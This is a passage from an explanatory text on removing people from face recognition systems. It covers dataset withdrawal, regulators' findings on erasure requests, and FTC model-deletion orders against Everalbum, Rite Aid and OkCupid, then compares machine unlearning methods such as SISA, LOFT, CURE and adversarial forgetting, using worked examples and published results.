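In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined what had happened to MS-Celeb-1M in the two years since Microsoft withdrew it. They analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited it or either of two other datasets of faces and people. The photographs were still available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, and researchers were still publishing work that used them. Other groups had removed mislabelled pictures and released the cleaned versions under new names, so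 a researcher could easily use the photographs without knowing that Microsoft had withdrawn them. Developers had also published models trained on the photographs, which anyone could download without handling the dataset.

Microsoft gave little public explanation at the time, and people who already had the data were not clearly told to stop using it. A better notice might have persuaded some of them, but it could not have reached everyone, because a publisher that offers a free download may have no record of who took it. The GDPR requires a controller to tell the organisations that received the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a public dataset comes close to meeting that exception. If Marta's developer had shared its photographs only with named customers, it could write to each of them.

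### How organisations handle erasure requests

Clearview is an extreme case. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) gives a more typical picture. It combines the findings of 32 European regulators, who asked organisations during 2025 how they handled erasure requests. The regulators contacted 7,943 organisations and received answers from 764, more than half of them in the public sector. The review was not about face recognition, but many of the problems it found would also affect that field.

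Most of these organisations had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years, and many had never worked out how to handle one. Seventeen regulators found organisations with missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures. Some organisations closed a person's online account but left the data in their internal systems. Almost two thirds of the regulators still rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it high.

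Half of the regulators raised concerns about back-ups, which many organisations excluded from erasure by default. Suppose the arena erases Marta's template on Monday, suffers a ransomware attack on Thursday and restores its systems from Sunday's back-up. Her template would be in the gallery again, and the gate would recognise her at the next match. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may be unwise, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and repeat the deletions on the restored system. The arena would therefore have to keep a record of Marta's request, though a ticket number would be enough.

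Organisations also commonly anonymised data instead of deleting it, and some only masked part of a record or replaced a name with a code. This would be particularly ineffective for a face template. If the arena removed Marta's name and ticket number from her template, the next photograph of her would still match it.

Actual practice is probably somewhat worse than these findings suggest. Answering was often voluntary, and in four countries where regulators contacted large numbers of organisations, between 0.6 and 14 per cent replied. The EDPB says some may not have replied because they feared an investigation or had no procedure.

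### The case for deleting the model

Developers can often do without the photographs once they have finished training a model. If the only penalty for taking photographs wrongly is having to erase them, a dishonest developer can collect faces without asking, train its model, comply with every deletion request and still keep the model. A competitor that asked for consent would have spent more money and ended up with fewer faces. Deleting the model removes the dishonest developer's advantage. It also removes the need to find one person's influence among millions of weights.

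American lawyers call the forced deletion of a model algorithmic disgorgement, after court orders that make wrongdoers give up profits from their wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC first used it against a face recognition developer in 2021.

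That developer was Everalbum, whose photo storage app, Ever, grouped users' pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC's complaint, the company turned face recognition on by default for most users while implying that it was their choice. It also extracted millions of faces from users' photographs, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used them to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It told users that it would delete their photographs if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them.

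The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete those photographs, along with the embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them. The company also had to delete every model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with the faces of Ever users. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed this as a change from earlier cases in which companies had kept the algorithms they built from improperly obtained data.

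The order did not put Paravision out of business. The company said it had already released a new model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever users. This is partly what supporters of disgorgement want, because the company had to obtain its training data elsewhere. But it kept the customers and expertise it had gained while selling the old model. For a developer that can train a replacement quickly, the penalty is the cost of new data and some computing time.

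In 2023 the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over its use of face recognition in shops. Rite Aid had added tens of thousands of people whom it suspected of theft or other misconduct to the system, often using poor-quality images. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, after which employees followed customers, searched them or publicly accused them of shoplifting. The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs collected for the system and anything developed from them, including algorithms, and tell third parties that had received the photographs to do the same.

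That last duty addresses the problem of copies, at least where the company knows who has them. But the order would not necessarily cover the general-purpose model behind such a system. A vendor that had trained its model on other people's faces before Rite Aid bought it could keep selling the model.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for large sets of its users' photographs. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photographs, along with each user's demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and the two companies signed no agreement on how it could use the data. OkCupid's privacy policy did not permit the transfer, and OkCupid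 did not tell its users.

The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent group, Match, on 30 March 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two defendants from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete users' information, and would last for 20 years. They must keep certain records and submit a compliance report after one year. The order does not require anyone to delete photographs or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. It also does not require OkCupid to notify the people in the photographs, an omission that Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) contrasts with many earlier FTC privacy orders.

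Clarifai deleted the data anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), relying on Reuters, reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should not have settled for less.

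So people on OkCupid got roughly the same result as Ever users, but without an FTC order and more than eleven years after the transfer. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, so it could have benefited from them for most of that time. Deleting an old model also does little harm to a company that has since built better ones.

| Order | Photographs | Templates | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
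| British Columbia against Clearview, 2021 | Best efforts to delete those of people in the province | Best efforts to delete those of people in the province | Not mentioned |
| FTC against Everalbum, 2021 | Delete those of users who had deactivated their accounts | Delete those of users who had not expressly consented | Delete all those built even partly with users' faces |
| FTC against Rite Aid, 2023 | Delete those collected for the system | Delete, as data derived from the photographs | Delete those derived from the photographs |
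| FTC against OkCupid and Match, 2026 | No deletion required | No deletion required | No deletion required |

### Objections to deleting the model

Deleting a model also destroys the value of data that the developer used lawfully. Everalbum had mixed its users' faces with public datasets, and some of those users may have been willing to contribute. The order covered any model developed with Ever users' faces "in whole or in part", so one improperly used collection was enough to require deleting the whole model. This is harsh on a developer that made an honest mistake about a small part of its data. It is easier to defend when the developer mixed the data deliberately, because a developer could otherwise protect any model from deletion by adding some lawful photographs.

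Deleting the whole model is also out of proportion to one person's request. If each of the 100,000 people in the developer's collection contributed forty photographs, Marta's are 0.001 per cent of the total. If one person in a thousand asked for erasure each year, the developer would receive 100 requests. If it deleted the model each time, it would need a new one every three or four days, and the arena and every other customer would have to replace theirs just as often.

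But it matters why Marta is entitled to erasure. If she consented and then changed her mind, the problem concerns only her photographs. If the developer had no right to scrape any of the four million, the problem affects the whole collection, and 0.001 per cent is the wrong figure to consider. The EDPB suggested a graduated approach along these lines in a 2024 opinion on AI models. A regulator can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. Whether Marta could demand this herself depends partly on whether the model's weights count as her personal data.

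Model deletion makes more sense as a penalty that a regulator imposes for unlawful collection than as a routine answer to individual requests. Record deletion suits a single request to a cooperative operator, but it does little to discourage a developer that has already trained its model.

Both remedies rely heavily on the company's word. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement, so its managers could have been prosecuted for lying. But a regulator can't easily tell whether a copy of the weights remains on a forgotten server, and technical tests for traces of deleted data also have limits.

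The same cases are reasons to be cautious about such assurances. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had broken its promise to delete photographs, and that OkCupid and Match spent years concealing the transfer to Clarifai. When users asked about it, OkCupid told them any suggestion it had released their information was false. OkCupid and Match settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Their order lets the FTC demand documents and sworn reports from them for as long as it lasts, but gives the agency no such powers over Clarifai, which had the photographs and the models.

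## Making the model as if it had never seen the person

If the developer deletes Marta's forty photographs but keeps its model, her photographs still affect the weights. On one view, erasure means removing that effect too, so that the model could have come from training only on everybody else's photographs. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines machine unlearning this way.

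Under this definition, Marta and the developer don't have to agree on which part of the model is about her. The developer loses whatever her photographs contributed and keeps what it learned from the other 100,000 people. But Marta may want more, because even an open-set model retrained from scratch without her photographs would probably still match two photographs of her.

### Retraining and SISA

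Retraining from scratch without the forty photographs meets the definition exactly, but it can take hours. Fang and colleagues needed about 98 minutes to retrain a face classifier on roughly 80,000 photographs of 199 people. Retraining a general image classifier on 1.28 million pictures took them about 24 hours on four graphics cards.

The developer can handle several requests with one retraining. If it receives 100 requests a year, it could retrain once a month, since the GDPR gives it a month to report back. But each new model would compute different embeddings, so the arena would have to rebuild its whole gallery each month from stored sign-up photographs, or ask its visitors to enrol again. The developer would also have to keep everybody else's photographs for as long as it might receive requests.

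SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the amount of retraining. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training photographs into groups called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, it adds the photographs in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
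4. To process a new image, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.

When Marta asks for erasure, the developer finds her shard, goes back to the copy of that shard's model it saved before adding her slice, and continues training without her photographs. The other models weren't trained on her photographs, so they can stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, as long as the developer's records of who is in which shard are correct.

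Suppose there are ten equal shards. One request requires retraining one shard, which is a tenth of the data. If ten requests arrive together and land in shards at random, the average number of shards affected is

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5.

With ten shards and ten deletion requests, each shard has a 90 per cent chance of being unaffected by any one request and about a 35 per cent chance of being unaffected by all ten. The developer would therefore retrain about two thirds of the system. With 50 requests, it would retrain practically all of it. Using 100 shards would reduce the retraining, since ten requests would affect at most ten of them. But each model would learn from only 1 per cent of the photographs and would probably be less accurate.

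These figures assume that the developer keeps all of a person's photographs in one shard. If it scattered Marta's forty photographs at random, they would fall in 9.85 of the ten shards on average, and her request alone would require retraining almost everything.

Keeping each person in one shard creates a problem for identity recognition, though. If the developer of the office-door software divided the 200 employees among ten shards, each model would be trained to recognize only 20 of them. Whenever an employee arrived, nine of the ten votes would be for the wrong person. SISA is better suited to tasks such as age estimation, where every shard can contain examples of every class. An open-set system could compute ten embeddings of each face and average the similarity scores, but this would take ten times as much computing at the gate, and each model would be trained on only a tenth of the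 people.

Retraining can also reveal who asked to be removed. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by someone who can query a system before and after a deletion. The system's answers for a deleted person's photograph tend to change in a way that reveals that the photograph was in the training data. A customer that kept the old version of the developer's model could compare the two versions' answers for Marta. The attack works even against SISA, whose unlearning is exact, because it exploits the difference between the two versions.

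### Changing the weights of the existing model

The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent, which reverses training. In ordinary classifier training, the penalty for each photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right name, so a p of 0.98 gives a penalty of about 0.02. The software calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the penalty fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set and moves the weights along the gradient to increase the penalty.

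The difficulty is knowing when to stop. A model that guessed evenly among 200 names would give Marta's name a probability of 0.005, for a penalty of 5.3. Gradient ascent continues past this point because the penalty has no upper limit. The model uses the same weights for everyone, so it also becomes worse at recognising other people.

NegGrad+ deals with this by including the retained photographs. The developer minimises

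β · L(retain set) − (1 − β) · L(forget set),

where L is the average penalty and β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Each step makes the model worse on Marta's photographs while repairing some of the damage to its performance on other people's.

In random relabelling, the developer gives each of Marta's photographs a wrong name, chosen at random, and trains the model as usual. The penalty can't grow without limit, because the model has a definite wrong answer to learn. But a model that had never seen Marta would tend to pick the employee she most resembles, rather than a random one.

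SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, uses random relabelling but changes only some of the model's weights. The developer first calculates how strongly each weight affects the penalty on the forget set, then changes the most influential weights and freezes the rest. Fang and colleagues allowed SalUn to change half of their face model's 25.6 million weights.

All of these methods rely on labels. Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, developed a method for face models that doesn't need to know who is in each photograph, although the developer still has to know which photographs to forget. It has five steps:

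1. The developer copies the trained model. The original, called the teacher, stays fixed, and only the copy, called the student, changes.
2. The developer computes the teacher's embeddings of all the photographs. It then uses K-means, a standard procedure for grouping nearby points, to sort the forget set and the retain set separately into 100 clusters each.
3. For each cluster in the forget set, the developer finds the cluster farthest away and makes it the new target for those photographs.
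4. Training moves the student's embeddings of the forget set towards these targets. It adds a penalty for resembling the old embeddings, and another if the cosine with either the old embedding or the centre of a retained cluster exceeds 0.3.
5. At the same time, training penalises any change in the embeddings of the retained photographs. The developer recalculates the forget set's clusters every five passes through the data.

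Shivam and colleagues tested CURE on a model trained on about 490,000 photographs of 10,572 people. The aim was to make it forget 1,222 of them. The model's accuracy at naming those people fell from 80.85 to 6.91 per cent. Its accuracy on everybody else also fell, from 87.12 to 47.34 per cent, although it remained good at comparing faces from outside the training data.

CURE still got the highest combined score of the five methods compared. The score takes the proportion of accuracy lost on the forget set, subtracts the proportion lost on the retain set and halves the result, which gives 0.229 for CURE. It doesn't compare CURE with a retrained model, which matters because nothing in retraining would push the deleted people's embeddings away from their old positions, as CURE does. CURE also took 50 passes through the data, as many as the original training, so it isn't clear how much time it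 would save over retraining.

### LOFT

Fang and colleagues' method, LOFT, leaves all the original weights unchanged and filters the features, which are the numbers the backbone passes to the final layer. The filter is meant to remove the features that vary among Marta's photographs while keeping those that vary among everybody else's.

The idea for LOFT came from comparing original and retrained models on a set of everyday images. In the original model, the features of the class to be deleted varied about as much as those of the other classes. In a model retrained without that class, the features of the deleted class varied in fewer directions, and a summary fitted to the remaining classes described them poorly. LOFT tries to create a similar separation without retraining.

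First, the developer runs every training photograph through the backbone once and stores the features. The face model that Fang and colleagues used produces 2,048 features per photograph. The developer then calculates two covariance matrices, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies across a set of photographs and how much each pair of features varies together.

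Next, the developer looks for a small number of directions to keep. They form the columns of a matrix U, and all have length one and are at right angles to one another. The developer chooses U to minimise

J(U) = [tr(UᵀFU) / tr(F)]² + [tr(R − UUᵀRUUᵀ) / tr(R)]².

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix is the total variation. The first bracket is the share of the forget set's variation that passes through the filter, and the second is the share of the retain set's variation that the filter removes. If a share *a* of Marta's variation and a share *b* of everybody else's get through, the formula reduces to

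J = a² + (1 − b)².

With no filter, *a* and *b* are both 1, so J is 1. A filter that let through 10 per cent of Marta's variation and 95 per cent of everybody else's would have a J of 0.0125. The search uses only the two matrices, so the developer doesn't have to go back to the photographs.

Finally, the developer inserts the filter. The original model computes h(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the backbone and h is the final layer. The new model computes h(UUᵀg(x)). Suppose there were only two features, and other people's photographs varied mainly in the first while Marta's varied mainly in the second. LOFT would keep the first direction, so a photograph with features (3, 4) would reach the final layer as (3, 0).

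Fang and colleagues tested this on VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. They trained a classifier on 400 photographs each of 200 people and chose one person at random for it to forget. U had 21 columns. The table gives the accuracy on photographs that weren't used in training.

| Method | Uses retained photographs? | Accuracy on forgotten person | Accuracy on everyone else | Time in seconds |
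|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | 99.49% | 98.15% | 5,971 |
| Retraining | Yes | 0% | 98.21% | 5,870 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0% | 86.34% | 3 |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | 2.03% | 97.96% | 148 |
| Random relabelling | No | 13.20% | 95.27% | 6 |
| Random relabelling | Yes | 0% | 94.66% | 304 |
| SalUn | No | 5.08% | 95.59% | 10 |
| SalUn | Yes | 0% | 97.00% | 313 |
| LOFT | Only their features | 0.51% | 94.22% | 0.45 |

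Judging by the percentages, there were 197 test photographs of the forgotten person, so LOFT's 0.51 per cent is a single photograph. LOFT differed more from the retrained model on other people's photographs, where it made mistakes on 5.8 per cent, about three times the retrained model's 1.8 per cent. SalUn and gradient ascent both came closer to the retrained model when they could use the retained photographs. Gradient ascent in that form is close to NegGrad+.

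LOFT's advantage is speed, though the 0.45 seconds cover only the search for U. In a similar test on everyday images, computing the features and matrices took another 13 seconds, still far less than retraining. The face result also comes from forgetting one person, and Fang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

The test of repeated requests used everyday images in 200 classes, not faces. The model had to forget two classes in each of four rounds. In the later rounds, LOFT added a term to its formula to keep the previously deleted classes out. After the fourth round, LOFT's accuracy on the remaining classes was 72.50 per cent, compared with 75.72 per cent for retraining. Random relabelling without the retained images had fallen to 9.97 per cent, because each round added to the damage that earlier rounds had done to the weights. With the retained images, random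 relabelling reached 73.43 per cent, slightly better than LOFT, but it still recognised 9 per cent of the images in the two classes deleted in the last round, compared with 3 per cent for LOFT.

The extra term creates a privacy problem because the developer would have to store the covariance matrix of Marta's photographs, or the features needed to recalculate it, to keep her out after later requests. A face search engine's block list has the same drawback.

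Fang and colleagues state that LOFT gives no formal guarantee of privacy or deletion. Anybody who has the whole model and can identify the filter could remove it and get the original model back. The developer can make this harder by multiplying the filter into the final layer before releasing the model. This wouldn't work for the arena's recognition software, which doesn't use the final layer. The developer would have to apply the filter directly to the embeddings instead. Fang and colleagues didn't test LOFT on matching faces.

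A mathematical bound limits how far LOFT's outputs can differ from those of a retrained model, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that the forgotten person's features average to zero, although a classifier tells people apart largely by their average features. The bound for the forgotten photographs also includes a term that doesn't shrink no matter how well the filter works.

### Why zero accuracy on a deleted name proves little

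If a developer retrains the office-door classifier without one of the 200 employees, the new model can output only the other 199 names. Its accuracy on the deleted employee is therefore zero, whatever else it has learned.

A developer could get the same score by deleting that employee's entry from the final layer, without any unlearning. The backbone would still have all the weights that the employee's photographs had influenced. A line of code that hid the name from the screen would also pass the test.

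A failing score is still informative, because the model that named the forgotten person in 13 per cent of photographs after random relabelling had clearly not forgotten them. But once a method reduces that figure to zero, a better test is to show the model the deleted person's photographs and compare the names and probabilities it produces with those from retrained models. Fang and colleagues also used membership inference, which tests whether an image was in the training data, but it gave a perfect result even for the model that still named the person in 13 per cent of photographs.

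### Forgetting a person in an age or attribute model

The developer can't use this shortcut if the model's classes aren't people. Suppose Marta's photographs helped train a model that estimates age. Like the expression classifier, this model has to keep all its classes and lose only the effect of her photographs.

A model retrained without a person's photographs would still estimate her age about as well as it estimates a stranger's. The unlearned model should therefore match that accuracy, not drop to zero. If it did much worse, someone could tell from its unusual mistakes that she had been removed.

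This kind of task is harder for LOFT. Fang and colleagues used it to make a model forget 1,000 images chosen at random from a set of 100,000 everyday images, so the forget set contained the same kinds of object as the retain set. The original model classified 99.8 per cent of the forgotten images correctly, a retrained model 76.0 per cent, and the LOFT model 83.0 per cent. The LOFT model's accuracy on new images was almost seven points below the retrained model's.

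*Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (Choi and Na, 2023) introduces two face datasets for this problem. MUFAC has about 13,000 photographs of people in South Korea, sorted into eight age groups. MUCAC has 30,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled as male or female, old or young, and smiling or not. Both datasets also record who is in each photograph, so a researcher can delete every photograph of a given person. Nobody appears in more than one of the forget, retain and test sets.

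To measure forgetting, Choi and Na trained an attacker to distinguish photographs in the forget set from photographs of people the model had never seen, using only the size of the model's errors. An attacker accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Their combined score averages the model's accuracy on its main task and a privacy score, which is 1 when the attacker is guessing and 0 when it is always right.

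| Model on MUFAC | Accuracy at estimating age | Attacker's accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | 71.4% | 0.584 |
| Retrained | 48.8% | 54.5% | 0.699 |
| More training on the retain set only | 60.6% | 71.3% | 0.590 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 54.9% | 0.654 |
| SCRUB | 59.8% | 64.2% | 0.658 |
| Advanced NegGrad | 56.3% | 59.5% | 0.686 |

SCRUB trains a copy of the model to produce different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs on other data. Advanced NegGrad, Choi and Na's version of the idea behind NegGrad+, came closest to the retrained model's combined score. Continuing to train on the retained photographs alone did very little to make the model forget the people in the forget set.

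On MUCAC, the original model got a higher combined score (0.886) than the retrained model (0.863), even though it had not undergone any unlearning. The original was more accurate at the main task, and the attacker did little better than guessing even before unlearning. Because of this ranking, the combined score can't show how close a method comes to retraining.

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, kept closer to the definition. Entrants received a model that estimated age from faces and had to make it forget some of the people in its training data. Nearly 1,200 teams took part. Triantafillou, Kairouz, Pedregosa and colleagues reported the results in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024).

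The organisers ran the unlearning methods many times, because one unlearned model isn't enough to measure how often a method produces a given result. They also retrained the model many times and compared how the two groups of models responded to the forgotten photographs. Suppose a tester sees one response and guesses which group it came from. If the tester misjudges a share *a* of the retrained models and a share *b* of the unlearned ones, then, with δ at zero, the tolerance ε in the definition of unlearning must be at least ln((1 − a) / b). If the tester is wrong half the time about both groups, this lower bound is zero and the test has found no difference. If the tester is wrong 10 per cent of the time about both groups, ε is at least about 2.2, and some property of the model is nine times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

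The final score also fell if a method made the model less accurate than retraining did. The best entries beat the existing algorithms by this measure. Several of them deliberately damaged the model, for instance by resetting some weights or adding random noise, then repaired it by training on the retained photographs. The competition's test provides better evidence of forgetting than a single accuracy figure, but an ordinary developer couldn't afford to train hundreds of models to check one request.

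### When the original photographs are gone

A developer that deletes its training photographs right after training protects people's privacy in one respect, but can no longer retrain the model or use most of the methods above. In *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*, De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025) asked whether the person requesting erasure could help by sending one new photograph.

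MetaUnlearn requires preparation while the developer still has the data. The developer repeatedly picks some people from the training set and pretends they have asked to be forgotten. A small additional network receives one photograph of each of them, together with the main model's outputs, and computes a penalty. The developer changes the main model's weights by one step to reduce this penalty, then checks whether the errors on those people's other photographs have become similar to the errors on strangers, and adjusts the small network to do better next time. After many rehearsals, the developer deletes the photographs and keeps the small network. When a real request arrives, the developer uses the small network and a new photograph of the person to change the main model's weights by one such step.

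De Min and colleagues tested this on MUFAC and on two sets of celebrity photographs. When they used MetaUnlearn to make the MUFAC model forget five people, its accuracy on those people's training photographs fell only from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent. A retrained model scored 70.0 per cent, so MetaUnlearn achieved about 3 per cent of the necessary change. With ten people, it achieved about a third of the necessary change, but the model's accuracy on test photographs fell by more than three points. A method called Bad Teacher, which had access to the full training data, reached 67.3 per cent in the five-person test, close to the retrained model. This suggests that the missing photographs were a large part of the problem.

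On the celebrity photographs, forgetting was also harder when the new picture looked unlike the person's training pictures. De Min and colleagues think large age differences explain the poor results on MUFAC, which includes family photographs of the same person as a baby and as a teenager. Marta would have a similar problem if she sent a recent portrait to remove photographs taken many years ago. De Min and colleagues also found that accuracy fell most for retained people who resembled the forgotten ones, so somebody who looks like Marta could get worse results because of her request.

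*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep part of the information about each person in a separate memory. After training the main model, the developer averages the features of each person's photographs into a prototype and stores it in this memory. For a new image, the system finds the prototypes that best match the image's features and blends them, giving the closest ones the most weight. One small network adapts the blend, and another sets how much of it to add to the image's features. The final layer then estimates the person's age from the result.

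When Marta asks to be forgotten, the developer deletes her prototype. This doesn't remove her influence from the main model's weights, so the developer also trains the system for one more pass, using one new photograph of her and the retained photographs. This training aims to preserve accuracy for everybody else, make the main model less confident about Marta's age when it works without the memory, and keep the complete system's estimate of her age correct.

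In the five-person MUFAC test, the score on the forgotten people's photographs fell from 86.2 to 82.0, about an eighth of the drop needed to match the retrained model's 50.9. The third training aim may partly explain the small drop, because it trains the system to give the right answer for a new photograph of the person it is supposed to forget. A membership inference attack did little better than guessing, even though the score was still 31 points above the retrained model's. Fan and colleagues used a different measure from De Min and colleagues, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

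The result was much better on one of the celebrity datasets. After the system forgot five people, its score on them was 50.5, almost the same as the retrained model's 50.1. Several older methods also came within a point of retraining on that dataset, so the improvement wasn't necessarily due to the memory. Fan and colleagues didn't test the parts of their system separately, and they never removed more than 50 people at once.

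They report that handling a request was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time needed to build the memory. But "data-absent" in their title means only that the developer no longer uses the forgotten person's original photographs. The developer still needs the retained photographs, so it can't delete its training collection, and it also has to store a prototype for every person in that collection. Fan and colleagues treat these prototypes as sensitive but didn't test whether somebody who obtained them could reconstruct information about the people. A prototype is built in the same way as a face template, though one from an age model would probably identify people less reliably. Marta's developer would have to create 100,000 prototypes of people who had never enrolled in anything, in case some of them later asked to be forgotten.

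## Making the model unable to recognise the person

Even exact unlearning helps Marta very little if she wrote to the developer because she doesn't want cameras to track her. Any customer with a picture of her could still use the retrained model to recognise her.

On another view of the right to be forgotten, the developer should use adversarial forgetting so that the model can't connect one photograph of Marta with another. Zakharov pursues this aim because face recognition can be used to track people persistently without their permission. Neither Zakharov nor Öztürk and colleagues surveyed people who had asked for erasure, so the premise about what those people want is plausible but untested.

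### Why retraining doesn't stop recognition

Öztürk and colleagues tested their model on 1,000 people who weren't in its training data. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, it still matched 91.2 per cent of same-person pairs. For another group of people outside the training data, the system used templates averaged from several photographs, as the arena does, and matched 98.8 per cent. The figure for people in the training set was practically 100 per cent.

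Being in the training data matters more when the system searches a large gallery. Öztürk and colleagues built a gallery of about 53,000 templates and set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 searches for somebody outside it would return a match. The model correctly identified 90.2 per cent of the photographs of people who were in the training data and 74.4 per cent of those of people who were not. Retraining the model without Marta's photographs might therefore protect her from some searches, but most would still find her.

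The same happens with pictures of whole bodies. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, studied models that find the same pedestrian across different cameras. They removed half of the people from a training set and kept only four pictures of each of the others, which left 1,491 of the original 12,936 pictures. A model retrained on these pictures still ranked another picture of the right person first in 90.3 per cent of searches for a deleted person.

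A developer can train a good face model on pictures of people who don't exist. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, generated 12 million pictures of 300,000 invented people. A model trained on them averaged 94.93 per cent accuracy on five tests with real faces, compared with 94.79 per cent for a model trained on a smaller, widely used set of real photographs. The generator relied on an existing face recognition model, so real people's photographs probably contributed indirectly.

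In each case, the model has learned which features distinguish one face from another, and it can use them on any face. Marta's photographs contributed a tiny part of what it learned, and removing that part leaves enough to recognise her.

Some researchers don't regard this as a failure. Chen and colleagues argue that a deletion request concerns a person's contribution to the weights, not the model's ability to match people. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about generative AI: removing training data and suppressing unwanted outputs are different goals, and a deletion request under the GDPR may have nothing to do with suppression. Article 17 supports them in that it requires the erasure of data and doesn't mention recognition. But on this reading, Marta's right to erasure gives her little protection against the use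 of face recognition that worries her most.

### Weak and strong forgetting

When a model scores pairs of photographs, pairs showing different people mostly score near zero, and pairs showing the same person mostly score well above the threshold. Forgetting Marta means lowering the scores for pairs of her photographs without changing anyone else's.

Öztürk and colleagues define two degrees of success. Under weak forgetting, the scores for Marta's pairs fall below the threshold but remain higher than strangers' scores. Under strong forgetting, they have the same distribution as strangers' scores, so nobody can tell from a score that both photographs show her.

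Suppose again that the threshold is 0.30, and that two photographs of Marta scored 0.62 with the original model. If they score 0.22 with the modified model, the system no longer matches them, but 0.22 is still unusually high for two strangers. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.20 and recognise her again, but would also get more false matches. If they score 0.02, lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the system would also match a great many pairs of strangers.

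Strong forgetting also has to leave other people's scores alone. Öztürk and colleagues express the goal as finding a model that minimises

λ₁ · D(Marta's pairs, strangers' pairs) + λ₂ · D(others' same-person pairs, the same pairs before) + λ₃ · D(strangers' pairs, the same pairs before).

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, and the weights λ set the balance between forgetting Marta and preserving everyone else's results. One suitable D is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the scores in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. Before any forgetting, the distance between the scores for same-person pairs of the 1,000 people to be forgotten and the scores for pairs of strangers was 0.48.

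Both definitions cover only photographs from separate occasions. A neural network can't easily give very different embeddings to almost identical images, such as consecutive frames of a video. If two images differ by a distance d, and the network magnifies differences by at most a factor L, their score is at least 1 − L²d²/2. Ordinary tracking software can connect consecutive frames anyway, without recognising a face. Öztürk and colleagues therefore kept only one photograph from each occasion.

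### Pushing a person's photographs apart

Zakharov reverses the part of training that pulls a person's photographs into a cluster. The pairwise dispersion loss takes every pair of photographs of the same forgotten person, computes the score s, and averages the penalty

max(0, m + s),

where m is a margin that the developer chooses. The penalty falls as the photographs move apart and reaches zero when the score is −m or lower.

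Öztürk and colleagues used a margin of 0.35. Suppose three photographs of Marta have pair scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48. The penalties are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.83, and the loss is their average, 0.90. If training changes the scores to 0.10, −0.05 and −0.40, the penalties become 0.45, 0.30 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.25. Training stops pushing the last pair apart because its score is already below −0.35.

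With four or more photographs, the loss can't reach zero. Let x₁ to xₙ be the embeddings of n photographs, each of length one. Multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives

|x₁ + … + xₙ|² = n + the sum of all pair scores, with each pair counted twice.

A squared length can't be negative, so the sum of the scores is at least −n. That sum has n(n − 1) scores, so their average is at least −1/(n − 1). This limit is −0.5 for three photographs and about −0.33 for four, so four photographs can't all score −0.35 or lower with one another. For 25 photographs, the lowest possible average is about −0.04, and the loss can't fall below about 0.31.

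Forgetting is still possible, since a system with a threshold of 0.30 already rejects a pair that scores 0. But the average score can be low even when some pairs still match. Suppose the embeddings of 24 photographs form 12 identical pairs, with the 12 directions spread as evenly as possible. Every photograph has a perfect match, yet the pairwise loss is at its minimum because the other scores are all slightly negative.

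Zakharov's hard dispersion loss deals with this by penalising only the highest score of each photograph:

average over photographs of max(0, m + the photograph's highest score with another of the same person).

In the example with 12 identical pairs, each photograph's highest score is 1. The hard dispersion loss is therefore 1.35 at the same margin, so training keeps separating the photographs.

### Zakharov's retrieval results

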